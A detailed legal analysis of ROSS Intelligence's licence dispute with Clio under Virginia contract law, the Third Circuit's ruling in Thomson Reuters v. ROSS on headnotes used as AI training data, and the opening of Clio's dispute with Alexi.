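The messages support Clio's reading better than ROSS's. Jack asked about invoices, and Arruda's "things" could mean the invoices, ROSS's business or the licence. Neither message, as Ambrogi quotes it, mentions the updates, any overdue fees or how long the pause would last. Even the October letter from ROSS's lawyer, Hafenbrack, refers to "a mutual pause in invoicing", which is close to Clio's description.

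Still, the word "pause" suggests that Jack thought invoices might start again. A supplier that thought a customer had gone for good would normally send a final bill and close the account. Fastcase could hardly have billed ROSS again without delivering something.

Virginia's courts accept that two companies can change a written contract by the way they behave. But St. George, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Course of Dealing and Contract Modification in Virginia*, explain that the party relying on the change must show by "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence" that both sides intended it. If the change takes away a contractual right, the party must also prove that the side losing that right got something of value in return (consideration), misled the party into a worse position (estoppel), or knowingly gave the right up (waiver).

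In *Cardinal Development Co. v. Stanley Constr. Co.* (Justice Hassell, 1998), Virginia's Supreme Court held that the evidence was strong enough to show that a developer and a builder had changed their fixed-price contract. The builder had agreed to put in roads and drains for a housing development for $1,025,000. The plans for one section then grew from 42 lots to 62, and the developer's vice-president told the builder to go ahead and bill fairly for the extra work. The developer paid detailed invoices for the extra work for a year and a half, then stopped paying. The court upheld an award of $99,894.80.

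ROSS has much less evidence than the builder, who could point to a meeting, letters, completed work and eighteen months of payments. ROSS has two short emails, followed by five years in which neither company did anything under the licence. *Cardinal* also does not decide what happens if a contract requires changes to be in a signed writing, because the opinion mentions no such clause.

Judge White (2026), in *Inviting Structures, Inc. v. Margit E. Royal, et al*, considered a clause of that kind for the Virginia Court of Appeals in June. A landscaping contract allowed changes to the work only in writing, either signed by both parties or "approved via email". The landscaper argued that the parties had waived the clause by agreeing to changes informally. The court rejected that argument. It enforced the changes that the homeowners had accepted by email, as the contract allowed, but excluded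 a $3,450 charge that they had never approved in writing.

The opinion is unpublished, so later judges do not have to follow it. But White also cites a 2010 decision from the Eastern District of Virginia, where Clio sued, that refused to find a waiver of a similar clause. The Virginia law firm Gentry Locke calls the state's law on private contracts "a bit more conflicted" and contrasts such rulings with *Cardinal* in *Do Virginia Courts Enforce Notice Provisions for Change Work in Construction Contracts*.

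If UCITA applies, a clause that requires a signed record for any change is binding under the Code of Virginia's *Modification and rescission* (2000). ROSS could reply that the emails were signed. UCITA's definition of signing includes adopting an electronic symbol with intent to sign, so an email with the sender's name typed at the end may qualify. ROSS would still have to persuade the judge that the emails contained an agreement to suspend the licence and that a vice president of product had authority to make it. If that failed, ROSS could argue waiver, because an attempted change that lacks a proper signature can still operate as one.

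ROSS also relies on Arruda's alleged conversations with Walters and other Fastcase executives. Courts often refuse to consider evidence of conversations from before a written contract, but *The Parol Evidence Rule*, a chapter of a Virginia legal treatise, notes that this restriction does not cover later agreements. In *K. MacDonald v. Pruitt Title LLC and S.B. Cataliotti*, the Fairfax County Circuit Court likewise held that a later oral agreement can change even a clear written contract.

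The length of the update licence may be a problem for any oral agreement. Virginia requires a signed writing for several kinds of contract, including those that the parties cannot perform within a year, and each term of the licence lasted three years. St. George and colleagues point out that if a contract must be in writing, so must any change to it. Clio could therefore argue that a spoken agreement with Walters had no effect, even if the licence had no clause on amendments.

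Fastcase's internal records may be more reliable than anyone's memory of a conversation in 2021. They should show whether it marked ROSS's account as suspended or closed, and whether it wrote off any unpaid fees. Lawyers handling a merger also usually ask for a list of important customer contracts. If Fastcase put the ROSS licence on such a list in 2023, or vLex did in 2025, Clio would struggle to argue that Fastcase thought the relationship had ended. Its absence would prove less, because a contract worth $50,000 a year might have been too small to list.

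### Whether non-payment excuses Clio

Clio mainly argues that it owes ROSS nothing because ROSS stopped paying. In *Horton v. Horton* (1997), Justice Keenan wrote for Virginia's Supreme Court that a party that commits the first material breach cannot enforce the contract, and that the other party no longer has to perform. A breach is material if it "defeats an essential purpose of the contract", but not if it affects only a minor part of the bargain.

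In *Horton*, a wife promised to sign a power of attorney so that her husband could sell building lots without delay, and he promised to top up an account that paid her expenses. She never signed, she held up the sales, and some buyers went to a competing seller. The court excused him from further payments even though he had not proved how much her breach had cost him.

Paying the fee was ROSS's main duty in return for the updates, so a long failure to pay looks material, though a short one may not be. *Introduction*, another chapter on Virginia contract law, quotes *RW Power Partners v. Virginia Electric & Power*, where the court warned against using "an insignificant breach as a pretext" for escaping a contract. ROSS could argue that Clio, now a competitor, is doing this.

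Virginia's courts often judge how serious a breach is by comparing the money at stake with the contract's value. White cites a 1991 building case in which damages of more than 10% of the price made the breach material. In *Inviting Structures* itself, the homeowners had paid $192,170 of the $232,180 contract price, and the court held that their failure to pay the rest was not a material breach.

Whether ROSS's breach was material depends on the date and on whether the court counts the $900,000 backfile as part of the price. Clio says ROSS owed about $29,000 when it closed. That was 17.5% of the update fees due by then, but less than 3% of the total with the backfile. By September 2026 the unpaid instalments would have reached $312,500, or 69% of all the update fees and 23% of the total. If ROSS owed those later instalments, its breach was material by either measure.

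ROSS would therefore like the court to weigh the missed 2020 payments against the licence as a whole. That carries a risk, because ROSS's rights in the backfile are safer if the backfile and the updates are separate bargains. However, Clio isn't trying to take the backfile away in this suit.

The homeowners in *Inviting Structures* also had an excuse that ROSS lacks, since they withheld money because they believed the landscaper had not finished. BuildSmart (2026), a blog on construction law, describes another case in which a homeowner withheld only what seemed necessary to finish or correct the work, plus late fees under the contract. The court again found no first material breach. ROSS, by contrast, has not complained about the quality of the updates, and it was running out of money.

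ROSS answers that Fastcase cannot agree to stop invoicing and then, as Hafenbrack put it, "turn around and use ROSS's nonpayment as the basis for a material breach". This is an argument for waiver or estoppel, and ROSS could win it without proving that the whole licence was paused.

To prove waiver, ROSS must show that Fastcase knew of its right to payment and meant to give it up. Keenan wrote in *Horton* that accepting defective performance does not prove this by itself. St. George and colleagues describe a 2004 case in which the court held that Virginia Tech had waived its right to prompt payment from a company it was doing research for. The company could not pay on time, and the university knew it could stop work, but it carried on and agreed to wait for its money until 90 days after it had delivered a working prototype.

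Fastcase's case is similar in that Fastcase itself suggested pausing the invoices. But Virginia Tech kept working without pay, whereas Fastcase had already stopped the feed. Fastcase's email is consistent with a waiver of prompt payment for as long as ROSS was closed, but it is much weaker evidence that Fastcase meant to keep the feed available for years at the 2017 price. A party can also usually withdraw a waiver of future payments by giving reasonable warning, so Clio could argue that Newton's notice of breach withdrew this one.

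To rely on estoppel, ROSS would have to show that Fastcase's messages left it worse off. ROSS could say that it would have kept paying if Fastcase had kept sending bills, but that is hard to believe of a company with no product and little money. It could more plausibly say that it would have given notice before the September 2023 renewal. That argument might protect ROSS from a demand for later fees, but it would not help ROSS get the feed, because notice would have ended the update licence.

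An email about future invoices could not have excused ROSS from any payments it had already missed before February 2021. But by Clio's account, Casemaker and then Fastcase kept delivering updates for about seven months without payment. ROSS can argue that a supplier that keeps delivering has chosen to keep the contract going, even if it can still sue for the money.

Jack's email gives ROSS some support. She mentioned no overdue payments in the part that Ambrogi quotes, and ended, "We're all continuing to root for you and the team!" Fastcase may not have thought that ROSS owed it anything. Jack also may not have known, since she ran products rather than accounts and the merger with Casemaker was less than six weeks old.

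### Pause or abandonment

Two companies can end a contract without saying so if both act as though it no longer exists, which lawyers call mutual abandonment. After January 2021 Fastcase sent no decisions and ROSS sent no money, and Clio says ROSS did not mention resuming for more than five years. But the companies would have behaved the same way if they had only paused the agreement, which makes it hard for the court to tell whether they abandoned it.

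ROSS can point out that it told the public it hoped to come back. Fastcase also had reason to know that ROSS's copyright case with Thomson Reuters was continuing. In October 2021, nearly nine months after the shutdown, Thomson Reuters' lawyers filed a *Notice of Document Subpoena to Fastcase, Inc* (2021) in that case. So Fastcase probably did not think that ROSS had dissolved. But Fastcase could have known that its former customer was still in court without knowing that ROSS expected its old data feed back.

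Fastcase merged with vLex in April 2023, and the update licence came up for renewal that September. ROSS apparently neither wrote to the new owners to say it had a contract with Fastcase nor asked about the price of the next term. This may be Clio's best evidence of abandonment, because a customer that believed it had a valuable contract might have done at least one of the two.

ROSS could reply that it never gave notice to stop a renewal. Each renewal committed it to three more years of fees, so it had good reason to give notice if it had abandoned the licence. Clio would say that ROSS gave no notice because it thought the licence was already over, and the missing notice is consistent with either explanation.

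A better test is whether ROSS would have owed Fastcase $50,000 a year even if it had never tried to reopen. If so, the licence still bound both companies. If ROSS would have owed nothing, what it calls a pause was an option. ROSS could return at the old price or leave without paying, while Fastcase had to keep the offer open indefinitely. Companies normally charge for such options and put them in writing. In Hafenbrack's letter, ROSS expected to pay "the back-due amounts" only when it restarted, which sounds more like an option than a suspended contract.

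Based on the evidence now public, a court seems more likely to find that the agreement was abandoned, mainly because the silence lasted so long. That could change if Walters testifies that he had promised to hold the agreement open.

### How old the unpaid debts are

Virginia normally gives a party five years from the breach to sue on a signed written contract. UCITA gives four years, or one year from discovery if that is later, up to five years in total. A supplier notices a missed payment at once, so four years would be the usual period here.

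If ROSS's instalments fell due at the start of each quarter from July 2020, six of them, worth $75,000, were more than five years old when Clio sued, and ten, worth $125,000, were more than four years old. A time limit stops a party from suing over an old breach, but the party can ordinarily still cite that breach as its reason for not performing, so Clio can rely on what happened in 2020.

Arruda may have revived some of the debt. In Virginia, a signed written promise to pay an old contract debt restarts the time limit, and so does a written acknowledgement from which a judge can infer such a promise. If Clio ever claimed the fees, it could cite Arruda's June question about how much ROSS owed and his September offer to pay.

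The five-year time limit for suing also affects how ROSS presents its case. A claim that Fastcase broke the contract by cutting off the feed on 31 January 2021 would have expired in January 2026, so ROSS instead says that the two companies agreed to stop the feed, and that the breach came when Clio refused to restart it in the summer of 2026.

### Notice, cure and the invoice Clio would not send

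ROSS relies on the notice and cure term, but Clio argues that a material breach excuses Clio from performing even if it never formally cancelled.

Declining to perform is different from cancelling. Under the Code of Virginia's *Performance of contract in general* (2000), which is part of UCITA, a party need not perform if the other side's "uncured material breach" came first. It may cancel only if the breach is material to the whole contract or if the agreement allows it. This distinction helps Clio explain why the feed could stay off without a notice. But the word "uncured" helps ROSS, because it suggests that the excuse lasts only until ROSS pays. Keenan's rule in *Horton* does not require the breach to be uncured.

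The exact wording of the notice term also matters. The Code of Virginia's *Contractual modification of remedy* lets parties limit their remedies and even give up the right to cancel for breach, but its 2006 text makes a remedy written into a contract optional unless the parties expressly made it exclusive. Clio can say it kept its other rights if the 2017 licence merely allows a party to cancel after 30 days' notice, but ROSS has a strong objection if notice and cure is the only way to cancel.

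The 30-day cure period after Newton's notice of 24 September ran until 24 October, two days after Clio sued. The licence was apparently due to renew on 27 September, so if it was still in force and needed a notice to end it, it renewed during the cure period. The renewal would not have protected ROSS for long, because Clio could have cancelled the new term once the 30 days had passed without a cure.

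It is hard to say whether ROSS cured in time. Under UCITA, an offer to perform counts as a tender only if the party shows "manifest present ability and willingness to perform". Arruda's same-day offer to pay showed willingness but not that ROSS had the money.

ROSS could have removed the doubt by paying. It knew each instalment was $12,500, so it could have wired its own estimate of the arrears or placed that sum in escrow. It could still ask for permission to deposit the money with the court. A deposit now would not prove that ROSS was able to pay in September, but it would make it harder for Clio to dismiss the offer as empty.

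Clio's refusal to send an invoice also carries a risk. BuildSmart describes an implied condition in every contract that neither side will materially hinder the other's performance. The sum was in dispute, so it was reasonable for ROSS to ask for a figure. A judge who thought the licence was still in force might not let Clio withhold the figure and then complain that ROSS had not paid it. ROSS could also argue that Clio failed to act in good faith, which UCITA defines as being honest and meeting "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing".

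ROSS can also argue from the order of events, because Clio refused to turn the feed back on in the summer, before Newton had sent any notice. *Sources and Definitions of Contract Law*, a chapter on Virginia law, describes the doctrine of anticipatory breach, which lets one party sue before performance is due if the other absolutely refuses to perform. If the licence was in force and ROSS was not yet in material breach, Clio's refusal was the first material breach, and its later notice could not cure it.

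Virginia's courts consider which party breached first. In *Randall S. Peyton v. Countryside Orthopaedics, P.C., et al* (2001), Justice Kinser wrote for the court that a doctor could not claim severance pay because he had committed the first material breach. Clio will say that ROSS breached first, by years. That too depends on whether ROSS owed anything during the years when Fastcase sent no invoices.

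If the judge decides that notice and cure did apply, ROSS may gain only a chance to pay. Clio could send a new notice, and ROSS would then have 30 days to pay as much as $312,500, plus any interest, or lose the licence.

### Whether a dormant agreement renews

The agreement's text supports ROSS's claim that the update licence renewed in 2020, 2023 and 2026. Only notice from ROSS could stop a renewal, nobody claims that ROSS gave any, and Virginia's courts generally enforce plain contract language as written.

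The 2020 renewal looks valid because Casemaker kept delivering updates after 27 September and Fastcase continued until the end of January. Clio could argue that they were supplying ROSS informally, without a new term, but a supplier that keeps delivering under a renewing licence has probably renewed it. The licence therefore had more than two and a half years left when Jack wrote to Arruda in February 2021.

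The 2023 renewal is much more doubtful. A renewal clause can only extend an agreement that still exists on the renewal date. If ROSS and Fastcase had abandoned the licence by September 2023, it did not renew then or in 2026. If they had not abandoned it, the clause would have renewed it even though both companies were inactive, unless the licence made payment a condition of renewal, which Ambrogi does not mention.

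ROSS's claim that the agreement was paused also fits poorly with its claim that the agreement renewed on schedule in 2023 and 2026. If the whole agreement was paused, the three-year term should have stopped running too. ROSS would then have had almost 32 months left when it closed, and a term that resumed in June 2026 would last until about February 2029. ROSS would not need either renewal and would owe no fees for the years in between. Renewal on schedule would mean that the term kept running while the duties to pay and deliver did not, and a judge may ask which words in the emails produced that arrangement.

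If the agreement's term kept running, the fees probably kept accruing too, unless Fastcase waived them, and they would total about $283,000 for the years without updates. ROSS could avoid those fees by arguing that the term stopped, but it would then need much clearer proof that Fastcase agreed to freeze the entire contract.

Clio could also object that the agreement binds a supplier for as long as its customer likes. American judges are reluctant to read a contract as lasting forever, and some let either party end an indefinite contract on reasonable notice. The objection is weaker here because each term has a fixed length and Casemaker seems to have expressly accepted the arrangement. At most, the objection might let Clio stop the next renewal, in 2029.

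The judge might decide that ROSS's failure to pay excused Fastcase from sending updates, but that nobody had cancelled or abandoned the licence, so it kept renewing while ROSS was in default. This finding would fall between the two sides' positions and would be the most awkward one for Clio. Under *Horton*, ROSS still could not enforce the licence. Under UCITA, ROSS might regain the feed by paying what it owed, and the dispute would depend on whether Arruda's offer of 24 September was good enough.

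| If the court finds that | It favours | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Walters or another executive agreed to suspend the licence, in a form the law accepts | ROSS | The missed payments after January 2021 were not a breach |
| The emails paused invoices only | Clio, in part | ROSS could still argue that Fastcase waived prompt payment |
| ROSS had paid every update fee until it closed | ROSS | Clio would have to rely on the years in which Fastcase sent no bills |
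| Both companies had abandoned the licence by September 2023 | Clio | There was nothing left to renew or cure |
| Notice and cure was the only way to end the licence | ROSS | Clio sued before the 30 days had passed |
| ROSS could not have paid in September 2026 | Clio | Arruda's offer would not count as a cure |

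## The Thomson Reuters copyright case and what ROSS may still build

ROSS needs search software to make use of court decisions, and the copyright case with Thomson Reuters limits how much of its old software it can safely reuse.

### How ROSS's search engine worked

ROSS's software answered a lawyer's question by picking passages from about ten million court decisions and displaying the best ones in the judges' own words. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit's opinion, notes that the software wrote nothing itself.

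The hard part was working out which passages answered the question. A tool that only matches words might miss a decision about the "retaliatory discharge of a whistleblower" when a lawyer asks about someone "fired for reporting fraud". ROSS used machine learning to solve this problem. Its engineers gave the program thousands of questions paired with good and bad answers, and the program adjusted itself until it could usually tell the good answers from the bad. It could then rank passages for questions it had never seen.

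ROSS looked to Westlaw for these training examples. Westlaw already had something close to a full set, because its headnotes link to the passages in the decisions that support them. ROSS asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal research company, which wrote about 25,000 "Bulk Memos". Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from decisions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. That makes at least 100,000 graded passages. The irrelevant ones mattered too, because the program had to learn what to reject.

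Drafters at LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For example, a headnote stating that an employer may not dismiss a worker for reporting fraud could become a question about whether an employer may do so. LegalEase also used a bot to scrape text from Westlaw, according to Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

Montgomery-Reeves noted that the passage labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The memos therefore relied on Westlaw's editors for both the wording of the questions and the best answers. ROSS based much of its defence on the fact that its customers saw neither the memos nor the headnotes.

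### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020 for copyright infringement and tortious interference with contract (wrongly causing someone else to break a contract). The case went to Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware.

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a judge can give only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. On 25 September 2023 Bibas mostly refused. According to his later opinion on FindLaw, he thought a jury should decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, which in his view depended on how much they overlapped with the decisions. He also left fair use to the jury.

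The trial was due in August 2024, but Bibas postponed it after studying the case again and invited new arguments. On 11 February 2025 he ruled largely for Thomson Reuters. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, this was the first time a US court had decided whether using copyrighted works as AI training data was fair use.

Copyright requires only a little creativity. Bibas now compared a headnote editor to a sculptor, who makes something new by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, picking one point of law out of a long decision is creative enough, even if the headnote quotes the judge word for word.

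Proving that LegalEase had copied a particular headnote was harder. If a memo's question resembled both the headnote and the decision, the drafter might have taken it from the decision, which anyone may copy. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions while the decisions were worded quite differently. Bibas compared the texts himself. Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him explaining that he could judge the similarity because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes". He found that LegalEase had plainly copied 2,243 of the 2,830 headnotes, or 79%.

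Bibas then weighed the four factors that US judges consider when a defendant claims fair use.

| Factor | Favoured | Bibas's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | ROSS used the headnotes commercially, to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the original work | ROSS | Headnotes involve some creativity, but not much |
| Amount used | ROSS | ROSS's customers never received the headnotes |
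| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | ROSS meant to replace Westlaw and could also harm a market for training data |

The first factor depends largely on whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character. ROSS argued that it had turned headnotes into data about how questions relate to answers, and that this copying was only a step towards a product that contained no headnotes. Software companies have won cases with a similar argument. In the 1990s, for example, an appeals court let the game maker Accolade copy Sega's code to learn how to make games that ran on Sega's console.

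Bibas thought those cases were different because the companies had to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it. ROSS did not have to copy headnotes to learn what the law was, since it had the decisions. This is a strong answer, although ROSS wanted a large set of questions already matched to answers, which the decisions alone did not supply.

On the fourth factor, Sookman (2025) quotes Bibas explaining why he changed his mind. In 2023 he had thought ROSS might have created a "brand-new research platform" with a different purpose from Westlaw's. He now concluded that ROSS "meant to compete with Westlaw", even when he took the facts in ROSS's favour. He also saw an obvious potential market in "data to train legal AIs", and said it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had started selling such data.

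### The appeal and the UpCodes ruling

In April 2025, ROSS asked for permission to appeal before a trial on the remaining issues and called the ruling "doctrinally flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *ROSS Intelligence Appeals Originality, Fair Use Rulings* (2025). The Third Circuit agreed to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use of them was fair.

ROSS worded those questions in its own favour. It asked whether anyone could copyright "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. It also asked whether fair use covered internal training for a search engine that produced only non-infringing results. In its opening brief, ROSS called the use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025).

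The nonprofit Free Law Project joined a group of legal technology companies in filing a brief in support of ROSS because, it said, the case would affect whether new research tools could compete (Frank, 2025).

Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had the same purpose as Westlaw, to help researchers find the law. It also accused ROSS of bad faith for getting the content through LegalEase after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

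On 7 April 2026, while the appeal was pending, the Third Circuit decided another case about copyright and the law. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) writes technical standards and pays for the work by selling and licensing them. Legislatures often make such a standard binding by naming it in a statute without reprinting it, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains. UpCodes, a for-profit company, posted standards that had become law in this way. According to Reed Smith, it generally posted the editions adopted into law, which were often not the latest.

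ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction to make UpCodes take the standards down. The Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal because UpCodes would probably win on fair use. Three of the four factors favoured UpCodes, and the evidence on the fourth, market harm, was equivocal, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*.

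The court then ordered ROSS and Thomson Reuters to file extra briefs on the decision, and both sides claimed it helped them, as LawSites' *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* reported. At the hearing on 11 June, ROSS's lawyer relied on the decision in his first sentence, telling the judges they should "summarily reverse", according to a transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026).

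ROSS could reasonably compare itself with UpCodes, which had copied whole standards and shown them to the public. ROSS showed its customers only court decisions, so it could argue that if UpCodes' copying was probably fair, its own less visible copying should be too.

But UpCodes copied the law itself. Someone checking what a building code requires may have to read the standard it names, while a lawyer can read a court decision without its headnotes. Thomson Reuters (2026) made this distinction in its supplemental brief, arguing that ROSS had copied its editors' legal analysis to compete with it. It also pointed out that UpCodes' use was only minimally commercial and that ASTM had little evidence of market harm.

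*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Sterne Kessler, writing before the decision, read their questions as sceptical of ROSS.

ROSS also told the court about a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support ROSS's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

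### Why ROSS lost the appeal

On 29 September the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Thomson Reuters' materials "possess a creative spark" and that ROSS's use of them was unfair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for "a highly similar purpose".

Her opinion describes how editors write headnotes. They must pick out the most important points in a decision, include only the facts that matter and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. They generally follow the judge's language but must add enough context for a reader who doesn't have the decision. Choosing the points and adding context take some judgment, though following the judge's language leaves less room for it.

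The court had plenty of evidence that ROSS competed with Westlaw. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms did switch. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for LegalEase's actions. Its main remaining arguments were that the headnotes were not protected by copyright and that the copying was fair use.

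#### The market for training data

Montgomery-Reeves briefly explained ROSS's loss by referring to its competition with Westlaw in the market for legal research. Thomson Reuters had also claimed harm to an emerging market for licences to train AI. That claim matters more to other AI companies, because many of them use copyrighted works without selling a direct substitute.

The usual objection to counting lost licence fees as market harm is that the reasoning is circular. Anyone who copies without permission has avoided paying for a licence, so if a lost fee always counted, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner. Courts try to avoid this by counting only markets that already exist or that owners are likely to develop. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, ruling on Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train language models, refused to count lost training fees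 as harm. Both considered the training highly transformative.

Thomson Reuters has a better claim to a market for AI training data than many copyright owners. It had used its own headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw, so they had value as training data. But it had refused to license them to ROSS, and ROSS could argue that Thomson Reuters lost no sale because it would not sell to a competitor. Bibas answered that harm to a potential market is enough.

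#### Generative AI

The Third Circuit "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected other parties to test its reasoning almost immediately. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning does bear on generative AI cases.

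The distinction helps companies whose models write new text for many purposes, since they can more easily argue that their use is transformative. It would probably help a relaunched ROSS much less. If ROSS trained a chatbot on Westlaw headnotes and sold it to lawyers for legal research, the chatbot would write its own answers but still compete with Westlaw for customers.

### The dispute over merger

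Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. Under the merger doctrine, if there are only a few ways to express an idea, the expression gets no protection either, because protecting it would in effect give someone ownership of the idea. In 1967, for instance, a federal appeals court refused to protect a sweepstakes rule because there were so few ways to state it.

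ROSS can make a similar argument about headnotes. A legal rule often depends on exact words, and an editor who strays far from the judge's wording may get the law wrong. If Thomson Reuters can own a short, accurate statement of a rule, a competitor has to state that rule in different and perhaps worse words.

Dave Hansen's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours wide public access to authors' work, had also criticised Bibas's ruling.

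Bibas rejected the merger defence because there are many ways to express a point of law from a decision, and the Third Circuit likewise held that copyright protects the headnotes. Thomson Reuters could also cite *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), in which the Supreme Court held that a reporter of Illinois decisions could own copyright in the headnotes he had written, though not in the decisions.

The merger argument is weakest for the 2,243 headnotes in the judgment. Bibas chose them because the memo questions resembled the headnotes and differed from the decisions. Each point therefore had at least two wordings, the judge's in the decision and the editor's in the headnote, and LegalEase could have started from the decision.

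Hansen's concern is more persuasive for headnotes that quote a decision almost word for word. Bibas's sculptor comparison would protect those too, and a company that took the same sentence directly from the decision might have to prove where the sentence came from. Bibas's method of finding infringement reduces that risk, because he did not assume copying from the headnote if the decision could have been the source.

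### What the courts still have to decide

The Third Circuit refused on 2 December to rehear the case, so ROSS has until 2 March 2027 to petition the Supreme Court, unless a justice extends the deadline. When ROSS asked in October for more time to seek that rehearing, it called the ruling "the first appellate case to address" whether AI training on copyrighted works is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). This shows why the issue is important, but it may also lead the Supreme Court to wait, because the justices often take a case when appeals courts disagree. They are also less inclined to step in before the trial court has finished.

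A petition to the Supreme Court does not by itself stop the Delaware case. The Third Circuit would normally send the case back on 9 December, seven days after refusing a rehearing, but ROSS can ask it to wait while the Supreme Court considers the petition.

Bibas would then have to settle several matters or put them to a jury. His judgment does not cover 587 headnotes from the batch he examined, or any others that Thomson Reuters says LegalEase copied. He also left open whether the copyright in some of the 2,243 headnotes had expired or had other defects. The appeal did not cover the claim that ROSS interfered with a contract.

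Damages are also undecided. A copyright owner can ask for its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or, if it registered the work in time, for statutory damages. These usually run from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

The total would depend largely on what counts as a work. If each of the 2,243 headnotes counted as one, the minimum would be about $1.7 million and the maximum for wilful infringement about $336 million. But the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so if the headnotes all belonged to a single compilation, Thomson Reuters could get no more than $150,000. The total could fall in between if they belong to several compilations. According to FindLaw, Bibas has said that the evidence has to go to trial if Thomson Reuters' theory of damages depends on specific headnotes.

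### What a relaunched ROSS could build

The judgment does not stop ROSS from searching, quoting or displaying court decisions. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Thomson Reuters disclaims copyright in the decisions its headnotes summarise. According to Stevens & Lee, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that ROSS could have built its product from the decisions it already had. So it would be awkward for Thomson Reuters to object if ROSS now did that, although ROSS's data licences may set limits.

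Using the old search model would be risky, though this is an inference from the rulings. They held that copying headnotes to train the model was infringement but did not decide whether ROSS may keep using the model.

ROSS could argue that the copying ended years ago and that the trained model contains no headnotes. A model that only ranks passages consists of numbers and has no obvious way to reproduce the text it learned from. Thomson Reuters could reply that ROSS would still be profiting from the infringement and ask Bibas for an injunction. Judges do not grant injunctions automatically in copyright cases, and Thomson Reuters would have to show harm that money could not repair. A relaunch would make that harm easier to show, because ROSS currently has no product that takes customers from Westlaw.

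Training a new model on the Bulk Memos would be even riskier. ROSS would have to copy the memos again, and after losing twice it could hardly say it believed the copying was lawful. That would expose it to the higher damages for wilful infringement.

Removing the 2,243 infringing questions would not make the memos safe. Those questions correspond to only about one memo in eleven, and drafters also used headnotes for other memos that Bibas has not ruled on. Rewording the questions would not be enough either, because the "great" answers often came from Westlaw's links between headnotes and passages. It is less clear whether copying those links alone would infringe. Each link records a fact about where a decision supports a point of law, but Thomson Reuters could claim that choosing thousands of them took creativity.

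ROSS also can't delete the memos, because they are evidence in an ongoing case. It could keep them with its lawyers, away from the engineers building the new product. This separation would help ROSS show that it created its new training material independently, which copyright allows even if the result resembles a headnote.

ROSS has safer ways to get that material. Lawyers could write new questions directly from decisions, or a language model could read a passage and draft a question that it answers. Many current models can also judge, without special training on legal examples, whether a passage answers a question. Such examples were hard to get when ROSS hired LegalEase, but they are now much easier to replace than five years of missing court decisions.

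Starting again under a new company might not protect new investors' money from Thomson Reuters, because a court could treat the new company as a continuation of the old one. Moving to a new company could also weaken ROSS's position against Clio, because ROSS Intelligence holds the 2017 licence and might need Clio's consent to transfer it.

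## Clio's contract dispute with Alexi over similar data

Clio is also in court with Alexi, a Toronto company that sells AI-written answers to legal questions. Fastcase licensed court decisions to Alexi in December 2021. It later ended the licence and, in November 2025, three weeks after Clio bought Fastcase, sued Alexi, alleging that it had misused the data. *Fastcase v. Alexi* is before Judge Richard Leon in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The case is further along than the ROSS case and has produced internal messages and sworn testimony, though the parties have blacked out much of their filings (LawSites, *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight*, 2026).

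### The 2021 licence

Alexi, which then spelled its name Alexsei, first asked Fastcase about US case law in 2019. On 6 December 2021, the companies signed a licence under which Fastcase supplied its US decisions and sent new ones daily. Alexi paid $240,000 a year, according to its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). The first term runs from January 2022 to the end of 2026, and the licence then renews for a year at a time.

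Alexi's fee would total $960,000 over four years, more than ROSS paid for its permanent backfile. But Alexi apparently got no permanent right to the decisions, because buying the backfile was a separate option in the licence.

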